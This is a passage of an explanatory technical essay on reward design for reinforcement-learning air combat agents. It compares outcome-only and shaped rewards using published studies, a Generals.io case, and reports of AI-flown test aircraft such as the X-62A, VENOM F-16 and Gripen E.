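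A pilot who loses every fight has much the same problem as an untrained agent with an outcome-only reward, because the result is the same whatever they try. A useful opponent exploits mistakes but loses to good tactics. It should also fight like the air force the pilot may have to face, with the same habits and errors. Falco's head-on attacks won simulated fights but relied on perfect information about the opponent, so a pilot who practised only against Falco would be preparing for an enemy with information that real ones may not have.

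A reward for winning can't produce such an opponent, even with unlimited computing power. The designer needs another measure, such as how closely the agent follows a known doctrine or how much the pilot improves.

### The gap between launch and hit

In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an opponent loses health as soon as it enters the gun's cone. Beyond visual range, a missile that covers 40 km at an average of 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds to arrive. An agent that makes ten decisions per second makes 400 in that time. At the moment of launch, a discount factor of 0.99 per decision reduces the reward for the hit to 1.8% of its full value. Before the missile hits, the agent may have turned, dived and fired again, and all these decisions are closer in time to the hit than the launch that caused it.

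When an agent decides less often, fewer decisions separate an action from its outcome. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, made their agent hold each chosen heading and speed for about five seconds to stop it from oscillating between manoeuvres. The longer steps also reduce the discounting of delayed rewards. Forty seconds contain only eight such decisions, so at the same discount factor a hit keeps 92% of its value. An agent this slow could react too late to an incoming missile, so they left threat reactions and collision avoidance to existing hand-written rules.

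Piao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from scratch by self-play. They introduced what they called "Key Air Combat Event Reward Shaping", so their reward was sparse but not limited to the final result. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes these agents as trained on kills alone, which leaves out the reward shaping.

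Rewarding events such as missile hits is a compromise between rewarding only the outcome and giving feedback at every step. A simulator can record a hit without anyone defining a good position, but people still decide which events count and how much each is worth. The agents had an easier task than a pilot does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) reports that the agents chose among high-level manoeuvres and always knew where the opponent was.

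### Launch rules and rewards moved back in time

Designers can avoid part of the delay problem by not letting the agent learn when to fire. In *Supervision-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Action in BVR Engagement*, Han, Cheng and colleagues divide existing methods into those that learn when to fire from sparse rewards and those that follow a fixed firing rule. They argue that both approaches severely limit performance.

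Jiang, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. The critic had information about the whole situation during training, while each aircraft acted on its own observations. Expert rules restricted launches by distance, altitude and timing, which gave the agents a workable policy to start from. When a missile hit, the program moved the reward back to the step at which the aircraft had launched it.

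In the 40-second example, moving the reward to the launch raises the value of the hit at launch from 1.8% to 100%. The program can move the reward only after the missile arrives, but this works with PPO because it learns in batches. The move also changes the task slightly, because a hit is then worth the same however long the missile flies. Normally, discounting makes a hit after a short flight worth more than one after a long flight, which gives the agent a reason to get closer before firing.

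Moving the reward for a hit back to the launch step has another drawback if the missile needs radar updates from the aircraft that fired it. The agent has to keep its radar on the target after launch, but these later decisions receive no credit for the hit. It might learn to fire at good moments but not to keep tracking the target afterwards.

The version with returned rewards won more than 75% of its fights. Its sampling efficiency, a measure of how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience, was over 55% higher than that of the version with launch rules alone. Because both versions had the launch rules, the comparison supports returning the rewards but does not show that agents can learn when to launch without expert help.

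### Learning from missiles that miss

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot hand tries to move a block to one place and leaves it in another. With a sparse reward, the attempt earns nothing. The program stores the attempt a second time with the block's final position as the goal, so this copy counts as a success. After enough copies, the robot has learned to move the block to many places, including the one its designers wanted.

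*Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to missile launches. Its agent chooses manoeuvres and launches together during a fight but learns them in two separate processes, and only the launch decisions use hindsight. The agent won more often than the other methods in the paper's tests.

Relabelling suits launches better than whole fights. When a missile misses, its flight still shows where a missile fired from that position can go, so the program can relabel the place it reached as the target. But a real aircraft there might have turned away, and the missile would have steered differently to follow it, so the relabelled example can be too optimistic. A lost fight is harder to reuse because no sensible goal would make getting shot down a success. The method can therefore help an agent learn to shoot without teaching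 it when a shot is worth the risk.

### When two aircraft share one result

If a team receives +1 for a win, both of its aircraft get the same reward even if one scored the hit and the other contributed nothing. However, a reward for individual hits would give nothing to an aircraft that drew the enemy's attention so that its wingman could fire. Toubman therefore gave both aircraft the team's total probability-of-kill reward. In the thesis, Toubman also objects to an earlier reward for time spent out of danger, because briefly exposing one aircraft can be the right tactic for a pair.

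A shared result becomes less informative as the teammate improves. Suppose a team wins if either of its aircraft scores a hit, and a new manoeuvre raises one agent's chance of a hit from 20% to 40%. The table shows how much the manoeuvre changes the team's chance of winning, assuming the two aircraft score hits independently. The last column estimates how many fights it takes to detect the improvement, compared with the number for an agent that fights alone.

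| Wingman's chance of a hit | Team wins before | Team wins after | Fights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wingman | 20% | 40% | 1× |
| 60% | 68% | 76% | About 6× |
| 90% | 92% | 94% | Over 30× |

An agent with an excellent wingman learns little from a reward for winning, because the team usually wins anyway. This is another credit assignment problem, in which credit must be divided between aircraft instead of between moments.

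Pierron and Lahire describe several algorithms for this problem. The simplest, value decomposition, learns a separate value for each agent's action and assumes that the team's value is their sum. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network constrained so that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's. Each aircraft can then choose its own highest-valued action, and the combined choices are also best for the team. The agents still share one reward, but the learned values estimate how much each contributed.

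Dantas and colleagues build teamwork into the reward. In fights of two F-16s against two, their agents gain reward when they point at an opponent that is pointing away from them, and lose reward when the positions are reversed. The total adds up the scores for the four pairings of a friendly aircraft with an opponent, each between −0.25 and +0.25. A second term rewards combining a good angle with higher speed.

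Suppose one aircraft is in a perfect position behind both opponents while they are in perfect positions behind its wingman. With separate rewards, the first aircraft gets +0.5 and the wingman gets −0.5, so the first has no reason to help. With the team reward, these scores add up to zero for both aircraft, and the first gains by relieving its wingman. In the researchers' informal tests, individual rewards led agents to pursue conflicting goals and leave the formation uncovered.

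Air force pilots who watched recordings of the trained agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres. Dantas and colleagues say the agents cooperated without being told to, but the reward was designed to encourage good angles for the whole team. It had no term for destroying an opponent or winning, so high rewards show that the agents achieved good positions, not that they won. The fights were also limited to a horizontal plane and to opponents that did not adapt. The researchers propose adding a probability-of-kill term and training by self-play.

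### How small rewards at every step can rival a win

Many designers combine a reward for the result with smaller rewards during the fight. Toubman describes a 2018 gunfighting agent by Leuenberger and Wiering that earned 5 points for each bullet that hit and lost 25 if the opponent destroyed it. Five hits destroyed the opponent, so a victory was also worth 25 points. To keep the agent airborne, the designers added up to 0.1 points per step for altitude. Without discounting, 250 steps at the maximum height are worth as much as destroying the opponent.

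The same arithmetic applies to much larger rewards for the result. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, published in May 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained teams of two aircraft with this reward:

reward per step = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat.

The result is +1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a loss and 0 for a draw, paid once at the end. The threat term is a penalty of up to 1 per step that grows as an incoming missile gets closer. The advantage term is

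(1 − track angle / 180°) × exp(−distance / reference distance),

which is 1 when the agent points straight at a very close opponent and falls as the angle or the distance grows.

After weighting, a win is worth 300 points, while the advantage term gives at most 0.4 per step. But a fight can last 15 minutes, so the total advantage reward depends on the number of steps. The researchers give neither the length of a step nor the discount factor, so the next table compares three possible step lengths without discounting. The third column assumes the largest possible advantage. The fourth assumes the agent holds its nose 30° off the target at half the reference distance, which earns about 0.2 points per step.

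| Time between decisions | Steps in 15 minutes | Largest possible advantage | 30° off, half the reference distance | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 180 | 72 | 36 | 300 |
| 1 second | 900 | 360 | 182 | 300 |
| 0.1 seconds | 9,000 | 3,600 | 1,820 | 300 |

Holding an ordinary position for the whole fight earns an agent more than half the reward for winning if it makes one decision per second, and six times the reward for winning if it makes ten.

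Discounting changes this comparison. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the agent decides once per second and a win lies five minutes ahead. At the start of the fight, the win is worth 300 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 15 points, and holding the ordinary position until then is worth about 19. Ten seconds before the win, the win is worth 271 points and holding the position for those ten seconds is worth about 2. The agent therefore learns mainly from its angle and distance early in the fight and mainly from the result near the end. A designer may want this, but it depends on a discount factor and a step length that designers usually choose for other reasons.

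The advantage term could also discourage turning away after a launch, a useful tactic that Zhang's agent learned, because an aircraft that turns directly away here gets no advantage reward. The threat penalty encourages escape, but only once the aircraft has detected a missile. In the illustrated fight, the agents evade missiles first and turn back to attack later, so the advantage term did not prevent them from learning to defend themselves.

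The researchers also used evolution to search for better policies. Every 20 training episodes, the program makes five slightly altered copies of the policy network that both aircraft share and tests each in ten fights. If the copy with the highest average team reward beats the current policy by more than 5 points, the program blends some of that copy's weights into the current policy. This step scores the whole team over complete fights, so it doesn't need to determine which aircraft or decision earned the win.

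Ten fights are very few for such a judgement. If each aircraft receives the weighted result and the team wins half of its fights, chance alone shifts the average by about 190 points before discounting, far more than the required margin of 5. A copy could also meet that margin without winning more often, if each aircraft held the best possible angle for seven more steps.

The complete method reached a win rate of about 90% after roughly 1,000 episodes. The researchers removed its three main components one at a time, and training started or progressed more slowly without the evolutionary updates or the replay of useful past fights. They did not vary the reward, whose weights they had chosen by experience. The results therefore support the training method but don't show that this task needs rewards for advantage and threat.

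### Keeping the two kinds of reward apart

*Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* reported a conflict between sparse and dense rewards in January 2025. In response, it studied how pilots make decisions and linked rewards to different tactical intents, each with its own recognisable style of fighting. This makes the designer's preferences explicit instead of hiding them in one set of weights.

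Another solution is to use dense rewards for flying and sparse ones for tactics. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks for gunfights within visual range. Each type of aircraft has three low-level policies (engage, attack and defend) and a commander policy that chooses among them. Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN had a similar structure for a single aircraft.

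The low-level policies learn from handcrafted rewards. The Engage policy earns up to 0.05 points per step for a good position behind the opponent. The Attack policy earns a similar reward for position, plus 1 point for a head-on kill and up to 10 for a kill from behind. With a discount factor of 0.995, holding a perfect position forever would be worth 0.05/(1 − 0.995) = 10 points, the same as the best possible kill. The low reward for a head-on kill gives the agent a strong reason to manoeuvre for a better position first.

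The Defend policy receives a reward for increasing its distance from the opponent. Selmonaj and colleagues call this a potential reward, but it omits the discount factor and does not set the potential to zero at the end of the fight, so it lacks the guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved. This hardly matters here, because the policy's only purpose is to stay away from the opponent.

The commander receives only a reward for kills and a penalty of 5 for losing an aircraft. The researchers kept its reward simple so that it could discover its own strategy, but the kill reward still favors certain tactics, ranging from 1 for a head-on kill to 5 for one from behind. If an attack will end with one of the two aircraft destroyed, the chance of winning must be above 50% from behind, or above 83% head-on, for the expected reward to be positive. Falco's developers said it would accept a head-on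 pass with a 51% chance of winning.

These figures follow the text's description of the kill reward. The printed formula uses the track angle, which is close to zero in any gun kill, so it would give almost the full reward from every direction.

In three-against-three fights, the hierarchical team won 90% and lost 7%. A single-level agent that controlled its aircraft directly won none and lost 98%, although it had full information about the fight. With ten aircraft on each side, the hierarchical team still won 83%.

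This gap does not show which part of the method mattered, because the low-level policies had already trained through four levels of increasingly difficult opponents, while the single-level agent faced strong opponents directly. The researchers chose not to test the curriculum and the varied opponents separately. A fairer test of the reward would give the commander additional rewards for position and keep everything else the same.

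The results also give little evidence on how to divide credit within a team. Selmonaj and colleagues gave each aircraft its own rewards, so an aircraft that drew enemy fire for a teammate earned nothing for it. The opposing aircraft chose tactics at random with fixed probabilities, and a team may not need much coordination to beat opponents that do not coordinate.

### What is missing from comparisons of rewards

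The survey by Pierron and Lahire, which appeared at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, compares 22 systems in a table. The table lists each system's combat range, task, number of agents, algorithm, action type, simulator, use of radar and whether its code is public. It has no column for the reward, although Xinwei Wang and colleagues had called reward design the core of the subject. Pierron and Lahire mention reward shaping for only two systems, PHANG-MAN and the one by Piao and colleagues, so the survey does not show how many of the other agents learned from results alone.

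Finding out would often be difficult, since only six of the 22 systems have public code. Several long-range studies, including the one by Piao and colleagues, used a private simulator called WUKONG, so other researchers can't rerun the experiments with a different reward. Dantas and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to compare their agents with earlier ones, most of which run on closed simulators.

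Pierron and Lahire also list limitations that affect what agents can learn under any reward. Many simulators simplify radar or omit important parts of it, partly because the performance of military sensors is secret. Many studies also assume perfect communication within a team. One exception, by Kong and colleagues, limits radar range to 20 nautical miles and communication between teammates to 6,000 feet. Without such limits, an agent never has to choose between a good firing position and staying in touch with its wingman, even if it is rewarded for teamwork.

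Long training times make careful comparisons even harder. Bae and colleagues reported that each type of agent took 18 to 21 days to train in a simulation with a realistic aircraft model and noisy radar. Comparing four reward functions, with five training runs each, would take about a year on the same equipment if the runs were done one after another.

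## Generals.io, 2026: what an outcome-only reward costs in computing

Pope and colleagues called reward shaping necessary for their dogfight partly because the simulator needed so much computing. This could mean that an agent learns too slowly from results alone to be practical, or that it never learns at all. A short training run can't distinguish the two, because an agent that learns ten times more slowly looks much like one that isn't learning.

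The clearest evidence comes from Generals.io, a strategy game with a very fast simulator. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reported an agent that learned from wins and losses alone and beat the best human players. They also trained smaller agents with and without reward shaping to measure the difference.

### The game

Generals.io is an online game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. In the two-player version, each player has a base called a general and wins by capturing the opponent's. On each turn, both players simultaneously move units from one of their squares to a neighbouring one. When two armies meet, they cancel out one for one, and the larger army keeps its remaining units.

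Armies grow with territory, because every square a player owns gains a unit every 50 turns. A player can also use 40 to 50 units to capture a castle, which then produces a unit every other turn. This leaves the player weaker at first and stronger later. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, so they have to find the enemy general before they can attack it.

### Superhuman play from wins and losses

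The Generals.io agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game reached 2,048 turns. It started from random play, saw no human games and trained with PPO against its current self for seven days on four GPUs. It then played on the game's public ladder for two months, where it came first in all ten weekly standings, won 946 of 1,147 rated games and beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67.

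The Generals.io self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. With PHANG-MAN's discount factor of 0.99, a win 730 turns away would keep less than 0.1% of its value. Straka and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so a win kept its full value.

Since there is no reward until the game ends, PPO gives each move credit based on how much the critic's estimate of the result changes afterwards. The change on the next turn counts in full, the one after that 90% as much, then 81%, and so on. A move that raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore gets a credit of about +0.2 if the estimate then stays there, even if the win comes 500 turns later.

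The agent still needed a curriculum. According to the team, training on the full game from the start was not effective because a random player hardly ever captures the enemy general. The first games placed the two generals 2 to 6 squares apart. The distance grew in stages, eventually to between 17 and 28 squares, each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. Zhang's air combat curriculum widened its starting positions in much the same way.

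### What shaping added

For the comparison, Straka and colleagues trained eight agents with a smaller network on 18 by 18 boards, each on one GPU and with the same curriculum. Four received only the result. The other four also received a potential-based bonus with

Φ = 0.3 × army score + 0.3 × land score.

Each score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the players are level. The army score reaches 1 when the agent has 60% more units than its opponent, and the land score reaches 1 when it has 30% more squares. The potential drops to zero at the end of the game, so shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

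The team measured strength in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and 91% for a lead of 400 points.

| Training time | Average lead of the shaped agents | Win rate this lead implies | Win rate in direct games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 149 Elo | 70% | 75% |
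| 48 hours | 93 Elo | 63% | 65% |

The direct win rates are slightly higher because the ratings come from a tournament among 104 saved versions of the agents, not just from games between these pairs.

Shaping eventually sped up learning, but the agents without it also learned. For roughly the first seven hours, the shaped agents were behind on average. The team does not explain this, but the curriculum may be the reason. When the generals are a few squares apart, the quickest way to win is to march straight at the enemy, and a bonus for land is a distraction.

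At 48 hours, the shaped agent led by an average of 93 Elo, but the four pairs differed widely. Two were nearly level, at +2 and −1, while the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 in the others. With so few pairs, the average has a standard error of about 55, so the lead may have nearly disappeared by then or not shrunk at all.

### Will the lead disappear?

Straka and colleagues hypothesise that the lead would keep narrowing with more training. Their final agent played about 40 billion turns, compared with 2.6 billion for each agent in the comparison. It shows that rewarding only results, with a curriculum, is enough for superhuman play in this game. But they trained no shaped agent for that long, so one with the same computing power might still be stronger.

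There is a theoretical reason to expect the lead to narrow. Wiewiora showed that, for many learners, a potential works like an initial estimate of how good each state is. A bonus based on army and land counts is therefore useful before the critic is trained, but adds little once the critic estimates the value of positions better than those counts do. But in self-play, an agent's early behavior determines its later opponents, so a difference in style could last.

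In a separate test, the team saved computing without relying on shaping for the savings. They trained agents only on the moves with ratings furthest from zero, so each round of training needed less computing. After 24 hours, these agents were 150 to 250 Elo ahead of agents trained on every move. The two tournaments have different scales, but this gain is at least similar to the one from shaping, and it required no knowledge of the game.

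### Earlier tests with less training

Shaping had seemed more important for the previous Generals.io agent. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate strong human players and then improved it by self-play. A version with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of its games against one without, a lead of about 163 Elo. The unshaped version spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off.

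The agent was probably too aggressive because it had stopped at a weak strategy that further training, or a better training method, could overcome. Its style isn't evidence that a reward for winning makes agents too aggressive, because the shaping was potential-based and the reward itself can't have made that style optimal. The best 2025 agent trained for 36 hours on one GPU. The 2026 agent, which had no shaping, beat it 22–1, and the single loss was due to a connection failure.

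OpenAI (2018) had seen a similar pattern in one-against-one matches of the video game Dota 2. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than the usual agent with a shaped reward, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained on a shaped reward.

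Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) had less success with an outcome-only reward in *FightLadder*, a set of fighting games such as Street Fighter in which agents learn from screen images. They report that standard algorithms could not learn to play well from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they give no figures. They instead rewarded damage dealt minus damage taken, plus a bonus or penalty at the end. In Street Fighter II, damage dealt counted three times as much as damage taken, so two agents trading blows could both gain.

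FightLadder's settings may have contributed to the failure. The published discount factor is 0.94, at which a win 100 decisions away keeps only 0.2% of its value. If the agents with the win-or-lose reward used it too, the result would have had almost no influence on decisions that far from the end. The main two-player experiments also ran for only about 50 million to 700 million steps. FightLadder therefore shows that a standard set-up can fail with an outcome-only reward, but it does not show that a set-up with more training and a longer horizon would also fail.

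### The price of a simulated decision

Extra training takes little computing in Generals.io because simulating the game takes almost none. On one GPU, the 2026 simulator can run up to 42.8 million turns per second. At that speed, the 2.6 billion turns of one 48-hour training run would take about a minute, so nearly all of the 48 hours must have been spent running and training the neural network.

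In air combat, the simulator can be the bottleneck. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, designed for speed. In one-against-one fights, a single process handles about 261 decisions per second, each covering 0.4 seconds of flight. At that rate, 2.6 billion decisions would take 116 days, and the 40 billion that the final Generals.io agent used would take about five years. Researchers can run many copies in parallel, but each copy needs additional computing resources.

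Training time helps explain why the designers preferred shaping. If shaping halves the amount of training, it saves a Generals.io researcher a day or two, but it would have saved Lockheed Martin weeks, because one low-level policy took up to a month to train.

Other air combat researchers have reduced the computing they need by simplifying the task. In *BVR Gym* (2024), the agent decides only once every ten seconds and always starts from the same position. Its missiles launch automatically, so it can't learn when to fire, one of the decisions that make the task hard.

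Flight can now be simulated quickly. *NeuralPlane* simulates one step for a million aircraft in 0.2 seconds. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reaches 19.5 million steps per second on a GPU, with wind and realistic control delays. If each decision took 20 of these steps for each of two aircraft, that speed would allow nearly 490,000 decisions per second. But *FALCON-S* simulates one aircraft at a time without an opponent, and someone would have to add radar and missile models that run equally fast.

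### Continuous control

A Generals.io player chooses from a list of moves, while a pilot moves a stick and throttle continuously. This difference shrinks if a conventional autopilot flies the aircraft. In BVR Sim, the agent picks one of 15 changes of heading, 15 of altitude and 9 of speed, and whether to fire. That gives 4,050 combinations, compared with 4,761 on the largest Generals.io board, counting impossible moves. An agent that handles the controls itself, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, faces a harder search.

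Drone racing offers some evidence for that harder case. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones either alone or against an opponent. One reward gave credit for any progress towards the next gate. The other gave 10 points for passing a gate first, 5 for passing it second and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and violent manoeuvres.

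Among drones that trained alone, those with the progress reward flew faster when there were no obstacles but never completed a run when there were, because going around an obstacle means briefly moving away from the gate. The straight-line potential in the lava grid had a similar flaw. Drones that trained against an opponent with the sparser reward won an average of 91% of their simulated races against the other three kinds.

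Their performance also dropped less when they moved from simulation to real drones. Their average speed differed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 for drones that had trained alone with a reward for progress, and they crashed less often. However, there were only three real races for each pairing. The sparser reward was also far from outcome-only, because a drone earned points at every gate, which is more like rewarding missile hits than rewarding only a win.

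*Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar problems with a drone that flies loops and rolls. The sparse reward alone led to very inefficient exploration, and reward shaping led to greedy, inferior flying. Training with a curriculum and the original reward worked better than either.

### Chance and errors in the simulator

Once the map is set in Generals.io, the players' moves determine everything that happens. In air combat, a good shot can miss by chance, which makes each result less informative. Suppose chance reversed the result of one fight in four. The difference in average reward between a good decision and a bad one would halve, and the agent would need about four times as many fights to detect it. More computing can solve this problem by simulating the extra fights.

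More computing can't fix errors in the simulator. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 games from the public Generals.io site, and their simulator matched the site's own engine on every square after every turn. Air combat researchers can't check their simulators this way, because a real missile isn't a program with rules they can copy. When Sun and Tan changed only the guidance method of a simulated missile, its flight time to the same target fell from 36 to 28 seconds and its final speed rose from Mach 1.35 to 1.71. An agent that learns from results would probably learn to fire from different distances in the two versions, and if it trained in an inaccurate one, longer training would fit it more closely to the errors.

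Potential-based shaping does not prevent an agent from exploiting simulator errors, because it leaves the simulator's best policy unchanged, even if that policy relies on those errors. A designer who distrusts the simulator has to change the task, for example by adding a penalty for flying too close to the opponent. Some handcrafted rewards may be worth keeping for this reason even when computing is cheap.

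### The missing air combat test

No published air combat study appears to have run a comparable test at this scale, with a potential-based bonus, several runs per reward and enough training to see whether the gap closes. Zhu and colleagues trained one agent per reward, and their penalty was not potential-based. Toubman ran 150 repetitions, but the agents only adjusted the weights of handwritten rules.

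Researchers could now run such a test. BVR Sim already has a reward for winning or losing and terms for position, missiles and survival, and they can switch off any of these by setting its weight to zero. They would have to write the potential-based bonus themselves. Simulating eight runs of 2.6 billion decisions would take about two and a half years on one process, or nine days on 100 processes if the speed scaled perfectly. Training the networks would take additional time. If chance made learning four times slower, the simulation would take about five weeks on 100 processes.

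## AI pilots in real aircraft

An AI agent first flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A, in December 2022. Agents have since flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, Sweden's Gripen E and uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed ones. The agents' developers have described the manoeuvres and the people on board in some detail, but have published much less about the training and often nothing about the reward.

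"The AI flew the aircraft" can also mean several things. Responding to an opponent 40 km ahead, for example, might involve deciding to turn 30° left, moving the control surfaces to make the turn, and later deciding whether to fire. PHANG-MAN learned the first two jobs together, because it worked the stick and throttle itself. An agent can also learn only to choose headings and speeds, and leave the control surfaces to a conventional autopilot that engineers wrote and checked in advance. In either case, a person can keep the decision to fire.

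### The X-62A: from dogfights to a live target

According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme planned to test agents in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-size aircraft such as F-16s. The full-size aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that in early flights the agent flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons.

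In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off, and DARPA said they never needed to then. Neither side fired live weapons, and officials declined to say who won.

The team built up to these fights gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. American training rules set the minimum distance at 500 feet, a limit that Falco had sometimes broken in simulation.

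A designer can put a rule like this into the reward as a penalty, but the agent will break it whenever the estimated gain exceeds the penalty. With 5 points for a kill and a penalty of 1, breaking the rule increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a kill by more than 20 percentage points. A limit on violations during training, like the one Lu and Chen set on crashes, controls how often the agent breaks the rule in the simulator, but does not guarantee what it will do in a situation it has never met. Separate software that checks the agent's commands and can override them works regardless of the reward, as long as its measurements are right.

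The Air Force tested safety rules on the X-62A in 2026 in a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that engineers installed another company's agent and evaluated rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. The rules were probably separate from the agent's training, since the agent came from outside and the operators set the limits.

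Keeping the rules separate also helps when the software changes often. DARPA counted more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over the 21 test flights that led to the dogfights. Engineers can edit a few lines of conventional code and focus their tests on what those lines affect. If they change a reward, they have to retrain the agent, which may change every number in its network, so earlier flights are weaker evidence that the new version is safe.

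One team trained a liquid time-constant network and had it flying the aircraft within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot. The artificial neurons in this type of network respond faster or slower depending on their input. Either an outcome-only or a handcrafted reward can train such a network, so the network type doesn't show which one the team used.

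The same paper lists limitations of the X-62A, including that it could not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the sensor limitation in April 2026 with eight flights in which an agent carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet, using live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target.

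This task was harder in one respect than the AlphaDogfight contest, where the agents received the opponent's exact position. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not directly measure its distance, which many handcrafted rewards and tactics depend on. The task was easier in other respects. The agent had to reach an intercept position, and Ryan does not describe the T-38 as fighting back. The report contains nothing about the agent's reward.

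### VENOM: an F-16 with a switch

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme. VENOM adds a kit to ordinary F-16s, whereas the X-62A is one of a kind. The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can flip a switch to take over. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first modified aircraft flew two years after work on the fleet began.

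Because the core software is unchanged, the F-16's usual protections against pulling too hard or stalling presumably still apply to the agent's commands. If so, conventional software limits the learned policy's commands before they reach the control surfaces.

DARPA's announcement mentions no opponent, weapon release or reward. The flights tested whether the aircraft works as a testbed, so they are not yet evidence about learned tactics. DARPA will study those tactics in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which will use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. According to the test pilot's paper, AIR will also study agents that see only part of the situation and face conditions that drift away from those in training.

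AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), and long-range combat is the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at DARPA, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

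### Gripen E: two agents, one known training method

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E three times under the control of Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Saab (2025) reported that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft by itself in a fight beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot therefore still decided whether to fire.

A second, piloted Gripen played the opponent, and a safety pilot in the first Gripen was ready to take over, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Centaur tracked the opponent with sensor data. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data from command and control, Saab said. These variations make the test more informative than three flights from one starting position would have been. However, Saab's release gives no results showing how well Centaur fought.

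Centaur's training method is public in outline. GovConExec, citing Helsing's website, reports that Centaur learned by reinforcement learning and gathered more than 500,000 flight hours. That is about 57 years, nearly twice Falco's simulated flight time. The figure doesn't show whether Centaur learned from wins and losses or from a handcrafted reward.

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that an agent controlled the aircraft autonomously in scenarios beyond visual range. The article does not specify whether a safety pilot was ready to take over or who would have released a weapon. Sällström (2026) writes in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* that the agents are meant either to help pilots with tactical decisions or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside them.

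Saab's agents trained for millions of simulated hours and learned from the continuous evaluation of their actions against "defined objectives". The reward is unknown, since that phrase could describe either +1 for a win or a long list of handcrafted terms. The word "continuous" is only weak evidence of feedback during the fight, because it comes from a press release. Saab also says the agents use various AI techniques, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of their behaviour.

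### FQ-44A: coordinated, but learned?

The FQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by the American company Anduril, is one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly with crewed fighters. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two FQ-44As flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range on 26 October 2026 and carried out coordinated combat manoeuvres. They used Shield AI's Hivemind software. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), this was the first time Collaborative Combat Aircraft had flown together in this way, and they practised tactics for combat beyond visual range.

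People still set the task. According to a machine-written summary published with the Greek article, the two aircraft followed general instructions from an operator on the ground, without constant guidance. Earlier in October, Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 fighter pilot had given high-level directives to one of these aircraft in the air.

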